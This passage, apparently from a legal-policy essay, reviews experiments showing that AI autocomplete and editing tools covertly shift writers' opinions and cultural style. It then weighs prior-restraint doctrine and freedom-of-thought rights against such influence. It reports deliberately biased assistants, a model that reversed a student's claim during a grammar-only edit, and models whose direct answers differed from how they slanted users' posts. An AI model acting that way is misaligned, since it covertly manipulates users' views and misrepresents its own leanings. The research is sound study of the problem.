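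Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. Instead, they relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers later measured individual change directly in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The study consisted of two experiments with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail.

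In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. Another group had no autocomplete but first read a fixed list of the model's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the important question among unrelated ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided group. The average would shift that much if nearly half the writers moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, which suggests that writing alongside the software matters in itself. However, participants saw the list before writing the essay and the suggestions while writing it, so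 timing may explain part of the gap.

The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words. These people selected themselves, which usually weakens a comparison. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model tended to accept fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the model's position than average, so the comparison would understate how far they moved.

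The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not.

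About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The researchers expected a warning to help, as warnings have in some studies of misinformation. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither group's views shifted measurably less than those of people who got no warning. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The study could have missed a small benefit, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better. Even so, the result is awkward for lawmakers, who often address hidden influence by requiring disclosure.

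### What writers do when a suggestion appears

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how the influence works. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then watch a replay of their session and explain what they had been thinking at each point. Several had been working out a sentence when the software supplied one. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

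The researchers call the result reactive writing. Writers who see a suggestion start by judging whether it is acceptable, rather than by searching memory for something to say, and their standard can be low. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People then added their own examples, which made the suggested idea feel like theirs. Others argued against a suggestion but still wrote about the subject it raised.

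Nearly all of this happened while the writers felt in control. They could reject or edit anything, and they said so, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers took an average of 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so long reading suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer added some of their own text on it were 1.65 times as high.

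These odds probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because a suggestion continues whatever the writer has just typed. Someone already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying. The difference between the groups using the two assistants is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

Agarwal and colleagues tested an assistant that, like most companies' autocomplete, had no secret instruction to promote a view such as opposition to the death penalty. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half received short suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour any culture.

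The model still favoured one, always suggesting pizza or sushi first for food and Christmas first for festivals. Most Indian participants kept typing instead of accepting these suggestions, but their essays still became more like the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Further comparisons showed that Indian writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse.

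The suggestions changed more than the choice of food. The researchers trained a program to identify a writer's country from the emails alone, which mentioned no festivals or dishes. It was right for 83% of emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it, while random guessing would be right a little over half the time. Essays about Diwali written without suggestions mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with them tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many festivals.

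The evidence that the assistant changed what people chose to write about is much weaker. With the assistant, the number of Indian participants' essays about sushi rose from zero to three, and the number about Christmas went from three of 24 to five of 36. The researchers say the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

Editing software can also change meaning, even when it starts with a finished text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the essays far more than the students had in their own revisions, and in a common direction, even when instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar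 edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite.

In a separate trial with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that participants who let a model write much of their essay were 68.9% more likely than an unaided group to stay neutral on whether money leads to happiness. Those participants had chosen to use the model heavily, and people without a firm opinion may be more likely to make that choice. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

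*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports almost the reverse. Readers who didn't know which texts involved AI judged British writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when AI had helped them. In that study the model worked from the writer's stated opinion on a political proposal, while in the American trial people could ask the model for anything. Whether an assistant makes people sound blander or more extreme therefore depends on the task, which makes it hard for a writer to know what to correct for.

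Writers could edit the AI's paragraph as much as they liked but did so only 23% of the time, and warnings about distortion did not reliably change how often they did. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity. It fell by more than half when the researchers generated several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the most faithful one. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own also fell, from 59% to 49%, so a company that made its assistant more faithful might lose customers.

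### How a small tilt could spread

A slight push may matter little to one writer but more to a society in which everyone receives it. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that nine models shifted people's posts in consistent directions on subjects such as feminism and gun control, although they were told to preserve the posts' voice and meaning. The researchers then used a mathematical model to study what would happen if people kept reading one another's edited posts.

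Opinions in the model run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions their contacts express. The weight on the starting opinion, λ, measures stubbornness. The assistant changes the opinions people express, so a contact who holds opinion x appears to hold mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position towards which the assistant pulls everyone. A smaller m means a stronger pull.

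If everyone uses the assistant and is equally stubborn, and influence is evenly spread, the long-run change in average opinion is the assistant's one-off push multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the assistant pulls towards 0.7, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.3. The one-off push is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, about 1.9, so the average opinion eventually rises by almost 0.06. The push grows because people respond to edited posts, and the assistant then edits their responses too.

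In simulations on real social networks, the largest of many results was a final shift in opinion 8.9 times the one-off push, with 60% of users editing their posts. That figure depends on the assumption that people average the opinions they read, and nobody has observed such amplification in practice. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it has since withdrawn.

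### What the experiments cannot show

The experiments that found a change in writers' own opinions used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased. Experiments with ordinary assistants found changes in the text, or in how readers saw the writer, but did not test whether the writer's opinions had changed. It would be reasonable to expect ordinary assistants to have a weaker effect on opinions, but these studies don't establish one.

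They also don't show how long a change lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and the closest evidence on duration comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who discussed a dilemma with a language model reused its words and ideas in their own advice, but their values shifted only temporarily. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of a persuasive conversation had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

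Those people had a single conversation, whereas someone who writes email for a living may see suggestions every day for years. Repetition might sustain a small effect, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions. To find out, a company would have to turn suggestions off for a random group of users for a long time and compare their opinions with everyone else's.

### Why prior restraint is the wrong category

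The tenant who sees "came by today" can ignore it and type "took a bribe from my landlord", and the neighbours will receive every word. The suggestion forbids nothing, so it falls outside the definition in *Alexander*. It also doesn't physically prevent speech, so it falls outside Scordato's narrower idea of a restraint. The *Freedman* conditions don't apply either, because they require a censor to justify a refusal quickly and nobody has refused anything.

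Suppose the tenant accepts the suggestion, describes the inspector's visit and never mentions the bribe. A court reviewing a filter could read the blocked message and order its release, but here no message was blocked. Even the company's records can't show that the tenant would otherwise have made the accusation.

A defender of the doctrine could answer that the Court in *Near* looked at practical effect, and that Emerson's worries about breadth and secrecy apply very well to software that reads every sentence as people type it. But Near knew what he wanted to print, and the injunction made printing it dangerous. A slanted suggestion may change what the writer wants to say. If that counted as a restraint, a persuasive advertisement would count too. The doctrine's remedies also wouldn't help, because the writer is already free to publish.

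The doctrine could still be relevant if a government controlled the suggestions. A law forbidding assistants to suggest the word "bribe" would restrict what the software may produce, much like a law requiring every chatbot to refuse the subject. The tenant could object on similar grounds, though they could still type the word themselves.

### Freedom of thought

International law protects people's thoughts before they express them. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people act on a religion or belief, but the treaty allows no limits on thought itself. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions "without interference", also with no exceptions. Article 9 of the European Convention similarly protects freedom of thought. Article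 13 of the American Convention covers thought and expression together, and also bans prior censorship.

This fits suggestions better, because a complaint wouldn't have to identify a message that somebody stopped. It would concern the period when the writer is still deciding what to think, which is when the experiments suggest the influence occurs.

But the right is hard to apply. Article 18 forbids "coercion" that would impair a person's freedom to have a belief, and grey text that vanishes when the writer keeps typing does not coerce anyone. "Interference" is broader, but if it covered every influence on a writer's opinions, it would also cover much of education and publishing.

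| Influence | When it reaches the writer | Does the writer know where it comes from? | Who gets the same influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Before writing, and again when marking | Yes | A class |
| Editor | Usually after a draft | Yes | A publication's writers |
| Dictionary | When the writer looks something up | Yes, though few think about who chose the definitions | Perhaps millions |
| Ordinary predictive text | During a pause, often before the idea is complete | Partly. The software is visible but its leanings are not. | Perhaps millions |
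| Assistant secretly set to favour one side | During the same pause | No | Everyone who uses it |

No single column separates the acceptable influences from the others. Reach can't be the test, because a popular dictionary also reaches many people. Timing is more promising, but a colleague who finishes someone's sentences also intervenes early. Knowledge seems the most natural test, since people can discount a source they know to be partisan, but the opinions of participants whom Williams-Ceci warned about the bias still shifted.

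The case is strongest when the slant is both deliberate and hidden. If a government had email programs quietly steer people away from criticising it, a court could treat this as interference with opinion without threatening any teacher. Suggesting Christmas to someone who celebrates Diwali is a real fault in a model, but the tenant would have a much weaker complaint about it because nobody is trying to control what the writer believes.

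Relying on a right that has no exceptions is also risky, because courts may define it narrowly. German and Japanese courts did this with censorship to keep their countries' absolute bans workable, and judges would probably do the same with freedom of thought. They might protect people only against deliberate manipulation and leave ordinary drift in users' opinions to legislators, who can weigh an assistant's benefits against its harms.

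If a private company runs the assistant, the writer would again have to bring the complaint against the state, for failing to protect people from the company. An individual would also struggle to prove harm, because the experiments show an average change across hundreds of people and can't show that the tenant in particular would have written about the bribe.

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that unintended slant remains legal under both the EU's Digital Services Act and its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a shift of half a point on a survey might not qualify. The Act also has special rules for systems intended to influence elections, but a tool intended for polishing posts falls outside them.

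A law could instead require large companies to test their assistants for slant and publish the results, so that no user would have to prove what they would otherwise have thought. The tests would need to use people's real drafts, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's answer to a direct question is an unreliable guide to how it edits. The models they tested gave favourable answers about atheism but tended to shift other people's posts against it when editing them.

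Designers can also change when and where suggestions appear. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving those that might introduce a new idea to a sidebar. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. An assistant could support that habit by showing no suggestions until the writer asks for them. This would be less convenient, especially for writers who rely on suggestions most, so it makes more sense as a setting than as a legal requirement.
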